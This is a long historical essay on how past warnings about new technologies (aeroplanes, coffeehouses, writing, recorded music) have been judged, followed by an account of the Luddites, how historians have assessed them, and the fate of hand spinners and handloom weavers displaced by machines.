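In September 1908 the *Manchester Guardian* wrote that it could not understand "to what practical use" anyone could put a flying machine heavier than air. The quotation is genuine, and Pessimists Archive, which sides with the optimists, gives its context in *Aeroplanes, Airships and Beta Bias*. The Wright brothers had given a public demonstration a week earlier, and the newspaper was comparing their machine with airships. An airship could hover, needed no runway and carried many passengers at about 650 feet, whereas the Wrights had reached about 20 feet. The *Guardian* admired their "great feat of mechanical engineering" but thought that a plane flying so low would be an easy target and that its pilot would be too busy to observe anything on the ground.

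Six years later, armies were using planes for that purpose. Pessimists Archive calls the mistake "beta bias", which means comparing an early version of a new technology with a mature version of an old one. A reader objected in a comment that airships were hardly mature in 1908, when one of Count Zeppelin's had just crashed, and that they remained better than planes for long passenger flights until the end of the 1930s. Either way, the newspaper thought planes would be useless and didn't fear them, so the article is a poor example of panic.

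In 1511 an official in Mecca banned coffee with the support of two physicians, but the authorities in Cairo soon relaxed the ban. A London pamphlet of 1674, *The Women's Petition Against Coffee*, complained that coffee was making husbands impotent. The pamphlet was probably a joke, though writers still quote it as evidence of alarm.

On 29 December 1675, Charles II issued *A Proclamation for the Suppression of Coffee-Houses*. He objected that tradesmen were wasting their working hours in coffeehouses, and that "Idle and disaffected persons" met there and spread false reports about his government. He expressed no concern about coffee's effects on the body, and he also forbade the houses to serve chocolate, sherbet or tea, so he was evidently objecting to the gatherings rather than to coffee itself.

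Owners had until 10 January to close. On 8 January the king issued *An additional proclamation concerning coffee-houses*, and he never carried out the closure. Marshall (2016), in *London Coffe Houses*, reports that the king moved the deadline to 24 June to hide his embarrassment and then let the matter drop. The king was right that his critics used coffeehouses to trade news and rumor, but he was still on the throne when he died in 1685. His brother James II lost the throne three years later, more because of a Dutch army than because of coffeehouse talk.

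The oldest story is about Socrates, who is supposed to have feared that writing would ruin people's memories. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus answers that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories. They will also read a great deal without a teacher, and so will seem wise without being wise. Socrates agrees, and adds that a text cannot answer questions or defend itself. But he does not want anyone to give up writing. He allows that people may write for amusement and to store reminders for a forgetful old age.

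John Philip Sousa's attack on recorded music, published in *Appleton's Magazine* in 1906, is also genuine. People usually quote his question about whether a mother with a phonograph would still croon her baby to sleep, and less often mention that Congress was then revising copyright law and that composers had no right to payment when companies recorded their work. In 1909 Congress gave them two cents a copy. Feifer writes that Sousa "eventually allowed his music to be recorded", as though he had changed his mind, but Sousa's own bands had been making records since the 1890s, so he already knew the business when he objected to it.

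Here is how the seven compare, by the kind of claim each skeptic made and by what became of it.

| Story | Kind of skepticism | Did the prediction fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Bavarian doctors on trains | Warning of harm | Yes, but there is no sign that any doctors made it |
| Ottoman ban on printing | Protection of copyists, and some religious objection | There was no clear prediction, and no evidence of the decree |
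| IBM's five computers | Doubt about demand | IBM made no such prediction; Hartree's similar one failed |
| *Manchester Guardian* on aeroplanes | Doubt about usefulness | Yes, within six years |
| Charles II on coffeehouses | Warning of harm to trade and government | Right about hostile talk; the effect on trade is unknown |
| *Phaedrus* on writing | Warning of harm, and of a lost way of life | Probably right about memory; hard to judge about wisdom |
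| Sousa on recorded music | Warning of harm, a lost way of life, and unfair gains | Wrong about lullabies, probably right that families would make less music, right that composers went unpaid |

In the two clear failures by identifiable people, the *Guardian* and Hartree each doubted that a machine would be of much use. None of the seven stories is a clear case of someone warning of a serious harm that never came. Such people existed, including the bicycle doctor of 1896, and a different selection of stories would have included more of them. But the examples writers use most often are weaker evidence against warnings of harm than they seem.

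### Whose values should decide?

Whether Thamus was wrong depends partly on how much people should care about memory. In October 2025 the blogger algon33 published *The Doomers Were Right*, an essay about the habit of answering new fears with a list of old ones. The AI researcher Yann LeCun did this when he compared fear of AI with fear of coffee. According to algon33, most of the old fears came true. Books made people memorize less, coffee shops bred revolutionaries, and machines put textile workers out of work. The essay argues that these warnings look silly now because people today grew up with the results and do not mind them. The essay also gives examples from outside technology. Opponents of easier divorce, for instance, predicted more divorce, and divorce rates rose.

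Memory is the best of these cases. Performers in societies without writing could recite very long poems, and few people in literate societies can do anything similar. An ancient listener who prized that skill would think something important had been lost. Sousa might think the same if he learned how seldom families now sing together in the evening, another loss algon33 mentions. The coffee example is stronger for France than for England. In July 1789, two days before the fall of the Bastille, Camille Desmoulins called a Paris crowd to arms outside the Café de Foy.

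In *Our Little Apocalypses*, published on The Frailest Thing, the critic L. M. Sacasas writes that people move on from such losses because they forget what they had, or because they never had it and the losses "were always someone else's problem."

algon33's essay is too generous to the old warnings. If "coffee shops will destroy the social order" counts as correct because some revolutionaries met in cafés, then so does nearly any warning about a technology that changed anything. algon33 partly concedes this, admitting that the people who gave the warnings got many details wrong, often relied on a vague mood instead of a definite idea of what would happen, and expected much more ruin than came. They also overlooked benefits that, in algon33's view, made the changes worthwhile. The essay gives no evidence for its claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex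 works.

Feifer would go further and deny that much was lost. He thinks each generation mistakes a new form of something for the end of it. Friends who keep up through a WhatsApp group still have a community, even if their parents think community requires a pasta dinner. His argument is fairly convincing for phone calls and dinners but less so for epic poetry, because being able to look up a poem is not the same as knowing it by heart.

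It seems better to admit the loss and ask whether later generations have good reasons to accept it. Often they do. Charles II foresaw that coffeehouses would help people criticize his government, and most people today consider that a benefit of coffeehouses. They can defend this view without appealing to their own habits, since rulers who silence criticism tend not to hear about their mistakes. algon33 also cites people who warned that tolerating homosexuality would lead to the acceptance of other sexual behavior they disapproved of. Even if their prediction was accurate, that gives nobody else a reason to share their disapproval.

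Other changes of taste are less well founded. People grow attached to whatever they are used to, and someone who has never learned a long poem by heart can't easily judge what they are missing. Thamus had the same problem with writing, because he had never seen a library. The most useful witnesses would be people who had lived for years with both the old way and the new, but hardly any such testimony survives for the older technologies. Without it, someone scoring the predictions can still check whether the predicted change happened and leave open whether it was bad. By that measure Thamus did well on memory, and a reader can accept this and still be glad to have books.

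### Was fear of technology common?

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who has written several books critical of digital distraction, objects both to the conclusion people draw from these stories and to the history behind it. Interviewers often ask him whether worry about smartphones is just another passing panic. He takes their reasoning to be that some technologies frightened people and turned out to be harmless, smartphones frighten people, and therefore smartphones will turn out to be harmless. That conclusion would follow only if every frightening technology had been harmless, and he names nuclear weapons, unregulated industrial food and television as exceptions. These exceptions show that past false alarms can't make us certain a new warning is wrong, but they don't rule out a presumption against new warnings.

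Newport argued in a WIRED op-ed that resistance to new technology was historically rarer than popular commentators suggest. His later post *On Thomas Edison, Technophobia, and Social Media Criticism* repeats the claim and distinguishes fear of technology from criticism of it. He says the technophobes of Edison's day did not understand electricity and rejected all of it, whereas today's critics of social media tend to be technologists who like the internet and dislike what a few companies have done with it. He compares these critics to Edison. Nobody thought Edison was afraid of electricity when he fought George Westinghouse, unsuccessfully, over whether cities should run on direct or alternating current.

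Several stories in this section fit Newport's claim about rarity. The skepticism attributed to the Bavarian medical establishment may have come from one barber. The reader who commented on the *Guardian*'s article called it an outlier for its time, when air shows were drawing huge crowds, and the American officers who watched the Wrights fly were keen to buy planes. IBM doubled the rent on the 701 before its release, and History of Computer Communications reports that customers paid it anyway, to the "total amazement" of the younger Watson.

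Some writers have even had to imagine their skeptics. Oatman-Stanford's *Don't Panic* begins with the invention of the wheel, when it says there were "surely some naysayers" who worried about jobs and unsafe speeds. Historical Blindness' *Raging Against the Machine* admits that nobody can know how people reacted to the first stone tools, then supposes that fear was common.

On the other side, Feifer and Anslow collected alarms about dozens of inventions, and some of the people who raised such alarms had power. Charles II was a king, and a medical journal reported in 1890 that Philadelphia had banned phonographs from a city park because they might injure the ear. But a small minority can produce many clippings, especially since editors have more reason to print an alarming letter than one from a reader who likes the new invention. To find out how common fear was, someone would have to count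 the hostile, friendly and indifferent items among everything a set of newspapers printed about an invention in a given year. Newport's post contains no such count, so his claim is plausible but unproven.

His distinction between phobia and criticism is harder to accept as a way of sorting people. Sousa understood the phonograph and still predicted a generation without souls. Edison is an awkward model too. During his fight with Westinghouse, he told the public that alternating current was deadly, and in 1889 he wrote that he would like to prohibit it. High-voltage wires were killing people in New York that year, but Edison also had a direct-current business to protect, and a ban would have removed his main competitor.

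## Who were the Luddites, and how have historians judged them?

The Luddites, the best-known critics of technology, were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. People now use their name for anyone who fears or dislikes new technology. Early historians mostly described them as desperate men lashing out at progress. Since the 1950s, historians have found that the Luddites usually chose their targets carefully and worried more about pay and the standards of their trades than about machinery in general. This newer view fits Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began, better than Yorkshire and Lancashire, where workers wanted to get rid of particular machines.

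### Three disputes under one name

The machine-breakers claimed to follow Ned Ludd, an apprentice who had supposedly smashed a knitting frame in Leicestershire in 1779. A Nottingham newspaper printed the story in December 1811, and nobody has found independent evidence for it. Workers in three regions used the name, but they had different grievances.

| Region | Workers | Machines they objected to | What the machines did |
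|---|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire and nearby counties | Stocking knitters | Wide knitting frames | Made broad pieces of fabric that employers had cut up and sewn into cheap stockings |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | Croppers, who trimmed woolen cloth with hand shears weighing 40 to 50 pounds | Shearing frames and gig mills | Trimmed the cloth, or raised its surface for trimming, with less skilled labor |
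| Lancashire and Cheshire | Mainly cotton weavers | Steam-powered looms | Wove cloth in factories, which pushed down hand weavers' pay |

All three groups were already suffering. War with France had closed foreign markets, and food was expensive. Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that in 1809 Parliament repealed a law that had kept unapprenticed workers out of the woolen trades. Workers' petitions for legal protection, one of which supposedly carried more than 130,000 signatures, achieved nothing.

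The stocking knitters themselves worked with a machine, the stocking frame, which had been in use for about two hundred years. Most rented their frames from hosiers, the merchants who dealt in stockings. They complained of falling piece rates, payment in goods instead of cash, and the hiring of people who had not served an apprenticeship. They also thought stockings cut from wide fabric were shoddy and hurt the trade's reputation.

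In February 1811, knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, broke into workshops and disabled the knitting frames by removing their jack-wires. They smashed nothing, and left the wires in local churches to be held until the hosiers behaved better. The hosiers did not give in, and on 11 March a crowd destroyed about 60 frames. Two weeks later a public meeting condemned the attacks but also resolved to restore the old piece rates. After a few more raids, the county was quiet for the summer.

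The attacks resumed in the autumn, when trade worsened and more hosiers used wide frames. On 10 November, raiders forced their way into a hosier's house at Bulwell. One of them died of a gunshot wound, but the others destroyed the furniture and all the wide frames, leaving the standard frames alone. By the end of February 1812, raiders had broken 624 frames in total, according to Russell's *The Luddites* (1906).

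A Nottingham magistrate wrote to the government on 6 February 1812 that the frame-breakers mostly resented hosiers who paid less than the accepted price. In the letter, reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, he explained that they broke those hosiers' frames and any frames made wider than the old ones. They seldom touched other property, and after a raid at Clifton they returned some cloth that one of them had taken.

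The magistrate admitted that some attacks had no motive anyone could trace. In one puzzling raid at Lenton in January, armed men struck a knitter named George Ball and broke five frames in his workshop. According to the reward poster, all five were working at full price, and Ball's workmen signed a statement that they had no complaint against him. They may have been telling the truth, but they depended on Ball for work, and on the hosier who put up most of the reward.

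In Yorkshire, the croppers objected to the shearing frame itself, because it did their job. Early on 6 March 1812, at least 30 men with blackened or disguised faces entered a cloth finisher's house at Linthwaite. They broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine, and their leader told a servant that they would blow up the premises if they found any machinery set up again. On 9 April, about 300 men wrecked the frames, cloth and windows of a mill at Horbury. Later that week, according to The Victorian Web, William Cartwright and a few soldiers defended his mill at Rawfolds against about 150 attackers and killed two of them. On 28 April, Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall. Some then began raiding houses for guns.

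In Lancashire and Cheshire, the steam looms stood in large factories that only a crowd could storm, and crowds often formed because of food prices. On 13 April, spinners, carters and coal miners took part in a food riot at Macclesfield, then attacked a steam-powered factory at Edgley and broke its looms. Later that month, rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton. Historians have usually treated this as a weavers' movement, but Binfield (2004) reports in *Writings of the Luddites* that overlooked documents show Luddites defending the spinning trade too.

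Many Luddites put their demands in writing. A man signing himself "Joe Firebrand" told three Nottingham manufacturers to stop making "those bad articles" and gave them 14 days to finish the work in hand. After that, he wrote, he would set fire to their houses, and their obstinacy would be to blame if children died. In May 1812 "E. Lud" told a mill owner to raise wages or suffer like the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, who had just been killed by an assassin unconnected to the Luddites. Smith quotes that letter in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*.

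The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, more than Wellington had taken to fight the French in Spain and Portugal in 1808, as Hobsbawm (1952) noted in *The machine breakers*. In March 1812 the Frame Breaking Act made breaking frames punishable by death. The maximum penalty had been 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. The poet Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. Also in March, a Nottingham court sentenced seven Luddites to transportation. The authorities later hanged four people at Lancaster for the fire at Westhoughton, and in January 1813 they hanged 17 men at York, 14 of them on a single day.

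By then most of the attacks had stopped. Binfield attributes this partly to troops and spies, but also to cheaper food, some wage concessions, and the end of the trade restrictions that had shut British cloth out of foreign markets. Raids continued on a smaller scale in the Midlands. In June 1816, attackers destroyed more than 50 lace machines at a factory in Loughborough.

### Blind revolt

The case against the Luddites began while they were still active. In March 1812 someone calling himself "An Old Weaver" distributed a handbill in Manchester arguing that machinery made goods cheap and so created more work for everyone. "When all but a few receive benefit, what right have those few to complain?" he asked. He compared the rioters to ferrymen on the Thames who had rioted because a new bridge took away their customers.

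Later writers also pitied the Luddites. Russell, a Nottingham antiquarian, admired their loyalty to one another and thought that intolerable suffering had driven them to crime. He still called frame-breaking a "strange and pitiful madness", because it destroyed the workers' means of living. He also misdated the raid on the Loughborough lace factory by thirty years.

J. L. and Barbara Hammond considered the Luddites' case more carefully in *The Skilled Labourer* (1919), a history based on government files. They took the workers' economic grievances seriously but distrusted the reports of a planned uprising, many of which came from paid informers. The older view persisted after their book, and in 1952 Hobsbawm quoted a 1950 history that dismissed Luddism as a "pointless, frenzied" peasants' revolt transferred to industry.

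### Hobsbawm's defense of machine-breaking

The Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm wanted to defend British labor movements, according to a note introducing a later reprint of his work. He thought other historians misunderstood machine-breaking because they had inherited old assumptions. Early nineteenth-century defenders of industry had held that workers were foolish to resist economic progress. Later labor historians, chiefly Sidney and Beatrice Webb and their followers, had held that peaceful negotiation achieved more than force. British workers had been breaking machines since the seventeenth century, and Hobsbawm distinguished two main types of machine-breaking.

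In one type of machine-breaking, workers damaged a machine to put pressure on its owner, not because they objected to the machine itself. They might also damage his wool, his finished cloth or his haystacks. Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". It suited people who had no strike fund and worked in scattered cottages, where a strike was hard to organize and easy to break. It also worked in mining, where owners might replace striking miners but nobody could work a pit while its winding gear was broken.

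The town clerk of Nottingham described the same logic in 1814. He wrote that knitters who owned their frames could simply stop working for a firm, but where the firm owned the frames, destroying them was perhaps the most effective way to coerce it.

Hobsbawm put the Nottinghamshire Luddites in this group, but he went too far when he wrote that they were not attacking new machinery at all. The magistrate listed wide frames as a separate target, and the raiders at Bulwell picked them out. But they objected to what hosiers did with the wide frames, and they were willing to go on using the narrower ones.

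In the other type, workers did oppose labor-saving machines, and Hobsbawm thought their fear was well founded. He argued that their hostility to a machine depended on how it would affect their own position. To protect their living, the silk weavers of Spitalfields in London rioted against new looms in 1675, against people who wore printed calico in 1719, and against low-paid immigrants in 1736. Printers accepted power presses after 1815 but later fought typesetting machines that threatened to downgrade them. Lancashire rioters in 1778–80 destroyed the large spinning machines that suited only factories and spared those with 24 spindles or fewer.

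He also found that resistance to machines was rarer than nineteenth-century industrialists liked to remember. Employers usually introduced machines in good times, when work was plentiful and few people objected. By the next slump, other workers were running the machines, and the hand workers could no longer stop production.

Many small employers sided with the workers because they wanted a stable local economy and feared competitors who could afford the new equipment. Wool manufacturers in Rossendale, Lancashire, passed resolutions against power looms several years before workers smashed any. In 1834 an observer accused some cotton masters of urging workers to strike against the first firms to enlarge their spinning machines. Hobsbawm argued that the innovators won largely because the national government took their side against local opinion.

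As further evidence of sympathy, Hobsbawm wrote that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, although many small masters must have known who had broken their frames. Fear may also have kept them quiet. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* reproduces a December 1811 notice that threatened informers with death.

Hobsbawm argued that machine-breaking had often worked. Weavers in the west of England destroyed cloth and tools in 1726–27, and the dispute ended in something like a collective contract. Northumberland miners burned pit machinery in the 1740s and won a sizable raise. In 1765 they smashed machines and set coal on fire, and won the right to choose a new employer when their yearly contracts ended. Even the threat of an attack could protect wages. A colliery manager told a parliamentary committee in 1829 that mine owners around Newcastle could not safely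 cut pay, because the men might destroy the mines.

Machine-breaking could also delay a new technology. Attacks by cloth finishers in Wiltshire in 1802 delayed the machines there for several years, and Hobsbawm thought that the farm laborers who broke threshing machines in 1830 were even more successful. He acknowledged that wrecking could not have stopped industrial capitalism, and that he could not tell how much of any delay was due to the workers and how much to employers who didn't much want the machines anyway.

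He thought people came to believe that machine-breaking never worked because the Luddites of 1811–13 were so famous and lost so quickly. If he was right, people judged about 150 years of such protests by their best-known failure. But his evidence is selective too, because he described disputes that workers had won without counting the ones they had lost. He wrote that recorded disputes involving miners and sailors in the north-east ended in victory or an acceptable compromise "as often as not", but this was his impression, not a count. His examples show that machine-breaking sometimes succeeded, but they don't establish how often.

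### Thompson and later historians

Older laws and customs had given workers some protection over wages and apprenticeship. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), Thompson called Luddism the "crisis point" at which the government abandoned that protection and imposed free-market economics on working people who did not want it. In his view, the croppers, knitters and weavers had a common cause, even though their machines differed. He also took reports of secret oaths and armed preparation more seriously than the Hammonds had, and believed that some northern Luddites were planning a revolution.

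Malcolm Thomis disagreed in *The Luddites* (1970), the first major study devoted to them alone. He found a local movement without a central leader or committee, smaller in Lancashire than others had suggested. He thought low wages were a more important grievance than machinery. He considered the oaths and traveling delegates peripheral, and saw no proof that Luddites in the Midlands had been in contact with those in the north.

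The evidence of contact between Luddites in different regions is thin, and it comes largely from people who were frightened or were paid to find plots. A spy in Huddersfield seized a letter addressed to "General Ludd, junior" from a "Peter Plush", who claimed to be secretary to General Ludd senior at Nottingham. Griffin calls such evidence "tantalising", but one letter that uses invented names does not establish much.

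In July 1812, Earl Fitzwilliam, the king's representative in the West Riding, sent the Home Office a reassuring report, which appears in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*. He had no doubt that people were banding together to make trouble, and the thefts of guns were real. But when he looked into reports of men drilling at night, he found nothing to support them, and he thought the country much less dangerous than others supposed. His report supports Thomis's view, though people plotting a rising would have tried hard to hide it from him.

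Adrian Randall's work on woolen workers, especially *Before the Luddites* (1991), shows how much the reaction to a machine depended on who was already doing the work. The scribbling engine prepared wool for spinning. In Yorkshire, scribbling was one of several jobs that men did in small workshops, and they accepted the engine after some early opposition. In the west of England, specialist workers relied on scribbling for their whole living, and they fought the engine for much longer. A general hatred of machinery could not explain why the two regions reacted so differently.

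Binfield's edition collects about 200 documents by and about the Luddites, including petitions and songs as well as threats. According to Griffin, Binfield found that their language resembled that of other English protests over the previous fifty years. The Luddites appealed to religion, custom and the community, and asked for an older order to be restored.

Recent research focuses less on factories and trade unions. Matthew Roberts, whose work Griffin discusses, found that more of the attacks in the Midlands were in villages than in towns, and that village knitters, unlike those in Nottingham, seldom went to law or organized in unions. Hobsbawm's comparison with trade unionism therefore fits the town better than the countryside.

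In *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural ‘Task–scapes’ in 1812*, Navickas criticizes Marxists who treated the Luddites as a stage in the growth of class consciousness, and others who saw them as an obstacle to the development of modern unions. She also draws on the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, who farmed near Wakefield. In April 1812 Tomlinson's neighbors heard that the Luddites were coming for their threshing machines, and many took the machines apart themselves. Tomlinson thought this foolish, since it would give laborers an idea they might not have had. He kept his own machine running and nobody touched it, though he spent part of one night guarding his grain with a gun. Two weeks later somebody burned a threshing machine about six miles away.

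### How the name became an insult

The *Oxford English Dictionary* dates the word "Luddite" to 1811 but finds its general, anti-technology sense only from 1970, according to BBC's *Are you a Luddite?* However, the general sense was in use by February 1947, when a writer in the *Houston Chronicle* disclaimed a "Luddite attitude" toward atomic energy.

The broader use of "Luddite" may be older still. *Who Makes the Luddites Rise?*, a paper presented at a history of science meeting in July 2026, traces it to late Victorian Britain. By then, popular histories and dictionaries had made the Luddites familiar, and journalists and officials across the empire used their name to classify other people's dissent. They treated new protests as a repeat of the machine-breaking, whereas people today may apply the word to someone who simply dislikes mobile phones.

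The scientist and novelist C. P. Snow helped spread the broader meaning when he called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites" in a 1959 lecture. The novelist Thomas Pynchon objected in an essay, reposted by bmartin01 (2012), that Snow used the word polemically, to suggest an irrational fear and hatred of science. In the 1980s, opponents called the miners' leader Arthur Scargill a "pithead Luddite" while he was leading a strike, though Smith points out that he was no critic of technology.

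The journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote *Blood in the Machine* (2023), has a political explanation for the insult. He told DJangi (2025), in *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, that the British state influenced many newspapers and set out to make the Luddites look foolish, and that the meaning stuck because they lost. The authorities did ridicule them, but the word seems to have become a general term for people who dislike technology only generations later, so government propaganda in 1812 cannot be the whole explanation. Writers like Snow may have found the name useful partly because few of their readers knew what the Luddites had wanted.

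Debate over AI has revived the word. Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (June 2026) quoted David Friedberg, a technology investor and White House adviser, who said that "the idea that AI is going to destroy jobs is a Luddite idea." This use is more historically accurate than calling somebody a Luddite for ignoring Twitter, since the croppers did fear for their jobs. Friedberg also meant that the idea is false. Whether the Luddites were wrong about their jobs depends on what later happened to textile workers' wages and employment.

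### Objections to the revised view

The Luddites now have many admirers. RIT's introduction to an interview with Merchant summarizes his book as showing that they "weren't against technology" but resisted employers who used automation to destroy their livelihoods. *The Luddites weren’t against technology, they were protesting industrialization* (Ingram, 2022) quotes the novelist Cory Doctorow, who compares them to the Boston Tea Party, whose members did not object to tea itself. *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* (Stening, 2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* declared a "Hot Luddite Summer" and that a group of young New Yorkers call themselves the Luddite Club.

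Some Luddites opposed particular machines, not just the way employers used them. The Nottingham knitters would probably have left the frames alone if hosiers had paid the old rates and made proper stockings. The croppers could not have made a similar bargain, because a shearing frame made most of their skill unnecessary at any rate of pay, so they wanted the frames gone. Many Lancashire weavers who attacked steam looms wanted those machines gone too. Neither group was afraid of machinery in general, but the claim that the Luddites only wanted technology used more fairly describes the Nottingham knitters better than it describes the croppers or these weavers.

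Admirers also tend to pass quickly over the violence. In February 1812 Byron told the Lords that the rioters had committed "every outrage short of actual bloodshed", but within weeks Luddites had murdered Horsfall. Their victims included poorer men too. In July a Huddersfield clergyman wrote that Luddites had raided his parish clerk's house and shot the clerk because they thought he had betrayed them. The clerk was in danger of dying, according to the summary of the letter in Bedfordshire Archives' *William Keeling, Huddersfield, to Samuel Whitbread II*. His shooting was not a form of collective bargaining, even though those were years of hunger and the state, which hanged Luddites, killed more people than they did.

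Another objection comes from the left. In *Against the Luddites*, segyges cites the *Communist Manifesto*, which describes machine-breakers as trying to restore by force "the vanished status of the workman of the Middle Ages." On this view the Luddites were defending the privileges of a craft, not workers as a whole. There is good evidence for this in Nottinghamshire, where wide frames let hosiers replace men with lower-paid women. Griffin reports that Luddites also broke some standard frames because women were working them. A woman who had just found work on a frame would have had little reason to support the Luddites. The men could reply, often correctly, that hosiers hired women and untrained workers to cut everybody's pay, but the women still lost the work.

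Some modern writers have recast the Luddites as critics of today's technology companies. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Une armée de justiciers*, a French edition of Thompson's chapter, presents them as fighting enslavement to the machine decades before Marx. In *The Return of the Luddites* (*The Progressive*, 2026), Conniff sees their spirit in students who reject AI and towns that oppose data centers. The media scholar Gavin Mueller told DJangi that the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike was "a classic Luddite struggle."

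Mueller's comparison is fair. The writers were skilled workers who worried that studios would use a machine to produce inferior work and pay them less, and they wanted rules for its use. The knitters had asked for much the same. DJangi's own example is weaker. She describes PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, as a successor to the Luddites. One of PauseAI's main fears is human extinction, and nothing in the knitters' petitions or threats resembles that.

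Binfield thinks that anyone who uses the word "Luddite" outside its historical setting, whether as a boast or an insult, shows ignorance of the conditions of the time. Few people will follow so strict a rule, and it would exclude some useful comparisons. But anyone who compares the Luddites with modern critics should say which Luddites they mean. Croppers whose skill was becoming worthless had a different complaint from knitters who wanted better pay for running a machine they already used.

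## Were workers right that machines would take their livelihoods?

Many workers were right that machines would take over their own trades, and some were right that they would be poor for the rest of their lives. People who predicted that machines would permanently impoverish workers in general, or leave most of them without work, were wrong. These predictions are easy to confuse, because someone who said "the machines will ruin us" could have meant any of them. Economic historians have paid especially close attention to three jobs that machines took over in Britain: spinning yarn, weaving cotton and threshing grain.

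### Hand spinning

In the mid-eighteenth century, women and children all over Britain spun wool, flax and cotton into yarn at home. They could fit the work around farm jobs, and in some months it was the only paid work they could find. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*, the economic historian Benjamin Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 percent of the population, worked at spinning around 1770. That probably made it the largest occupation outside farming.

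Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, by the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024). That fell to 2,000 hours with the machine Samuel Crompton introduced around 1780, and to 300 with the powered machines of about 1795. Workers destroyed some of the early machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines because they replaced people.

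Nobody collected unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider studied what happened to the spinners using more than 200 written sources that describe what work women could get in particular places. The most important are the books that the farming writer Arthur Young published after touring England around 1770, Frederick Eden's 1797 survey of the poor, and the replies that parishes sent to a royal commission on poor relief in 1834.

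Young and his correspondents found that work for women was widely available, and reported spinning in more than half of the places they described. Eden found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. By 1834 work was much scarcer. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied to the commission, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 percent reported none. Nineteen percent said the work was seasonal, though some of these parishes were also among the 34 percent.

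Different sources cover different places, so Schneider also compared the same places around 1770 and in 1834. At the earlier date, women could find work in all of them, and it was scarce or irregular in only one. More than 40 percent had spinning. In 1834, none reported any spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women.

Spinning machines caused only part of this. The population had grown quickly, and farms in grain-growing areas were hiring fewer people. The parishes were also answering a commission's questions about the causes of poverty, which may have encouraged them to complain. But several mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it, and people also blamed the machines in other sources from the time.

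The new factories employed far too few people to make up for the loss. In the 1851 census, less than 1 percent of the population held factory jobs that the machines had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Some former spinners must have found other work, but Schneider says the sources cannot show exactly how many did not.

His account conflicts with an older one. J. L. and Barbara Hammond wrote in 1919 that workers made no more attempts to stop spinning machines after the riots of 1779. They thought this was because growing trade soon absorbed anyone the machines displaced, and weaving in particular "offered employment to any surplus labor from spinning." Acemoglu and Johnson quote this passage and accept it.

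The Hammonds were writing about cotton workers, and for Lancashire they may well have been right. Cheap yarn greatly increased demand for weavers, and their number in the cotton trade rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. But even in 1820 the whole cotton industry, at home and in factories, employed about 366,000 people, only a little over half the number who had once spun. Most spinners also lived elsewhere. Humphries and Schneider (2018) explain in *Stranded spinsters* that hand spinning had been common in East Anglia and the West Country, whereas early mills stood beside rivers in the Peak District and Lancashire. Mill owners wanted many women and children but few men, so a family could seldom move there together, and some owners filled the places with orphans. The extra weaving work went mainly to men in the north.

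The Hammonds also inferred, partly from the end of the spinners' riots, that spinners had found other work. This is weak evidence, because a woman who lost her spinning work in a Suffolk village had no factory nearby to attack and may have become poorer and more dependent on her husband or the parish.

Schneider suggests several reasons why economic historians overlooked such a large loss. Women often combined several kinds of paid work and left fewer records of it than men did, so scholars underestimated how much they had worked. Some scholars also assumed that women had chosen to give up paid work for housework or leisure. Because there were no statistics on the spinners, researchers who relied on numbers left them out, although historians of women's work had discussed them. The spinners are another example of losers whom historians forgot, and forgetting them made machines look less harmful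 than they were.

### Handloom weaving

Weavers were the first to benefit from the cheap yarn. In their best years, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for four days' work. The trade was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so thousands of people, including many former spinners, took it up, and pay then collapsed.

| Year | Handloom weaver's weekly earnings in old pence (240 to the pound) | Handloom weavers in cotton | Power looms in Britain |
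|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 | 184,000 | Very few |
| 1813 | Falling | 212,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 99 | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 75 | 200,000 to 250,000 | At least 100,000 |

After allowing for prices, Acemoglu and Johnson find that handloom weavers' wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and fell to about a quarter of their earlier peak. In 1835, a parliamentary committee calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver could buy with a week's earnings. The average fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. Weavers who wanted help from Parliament had a reason to exaggerate, but the Hammonds found witnesses with no sympathy for them who described the same decline.

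The power loom cannot explain all of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (May 2026) summarized the research by saying that the power loom spread throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820 and that handloom wages collapsed as a result. But in 1813 there was only one power loom for about every 90 handloom weavers, and early power looms were hardly faster than handlooms. By 1820, after most of the fall in pay, cotton factories still employed only about 11,000 people in weaving. Crowding must have been an important cause of the early decline, since people kept entering the trade while wages fell. War had also disrupted exports.

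The weavers who attacked power looms in 1812 were partly wrong about why they were already poor, but they were right that the machines would take their livelihoods. The looms became much faster, and by the mid-1820s one boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver working at home. Pay for handloom weaving kept falling until the trade had almost disappeared.

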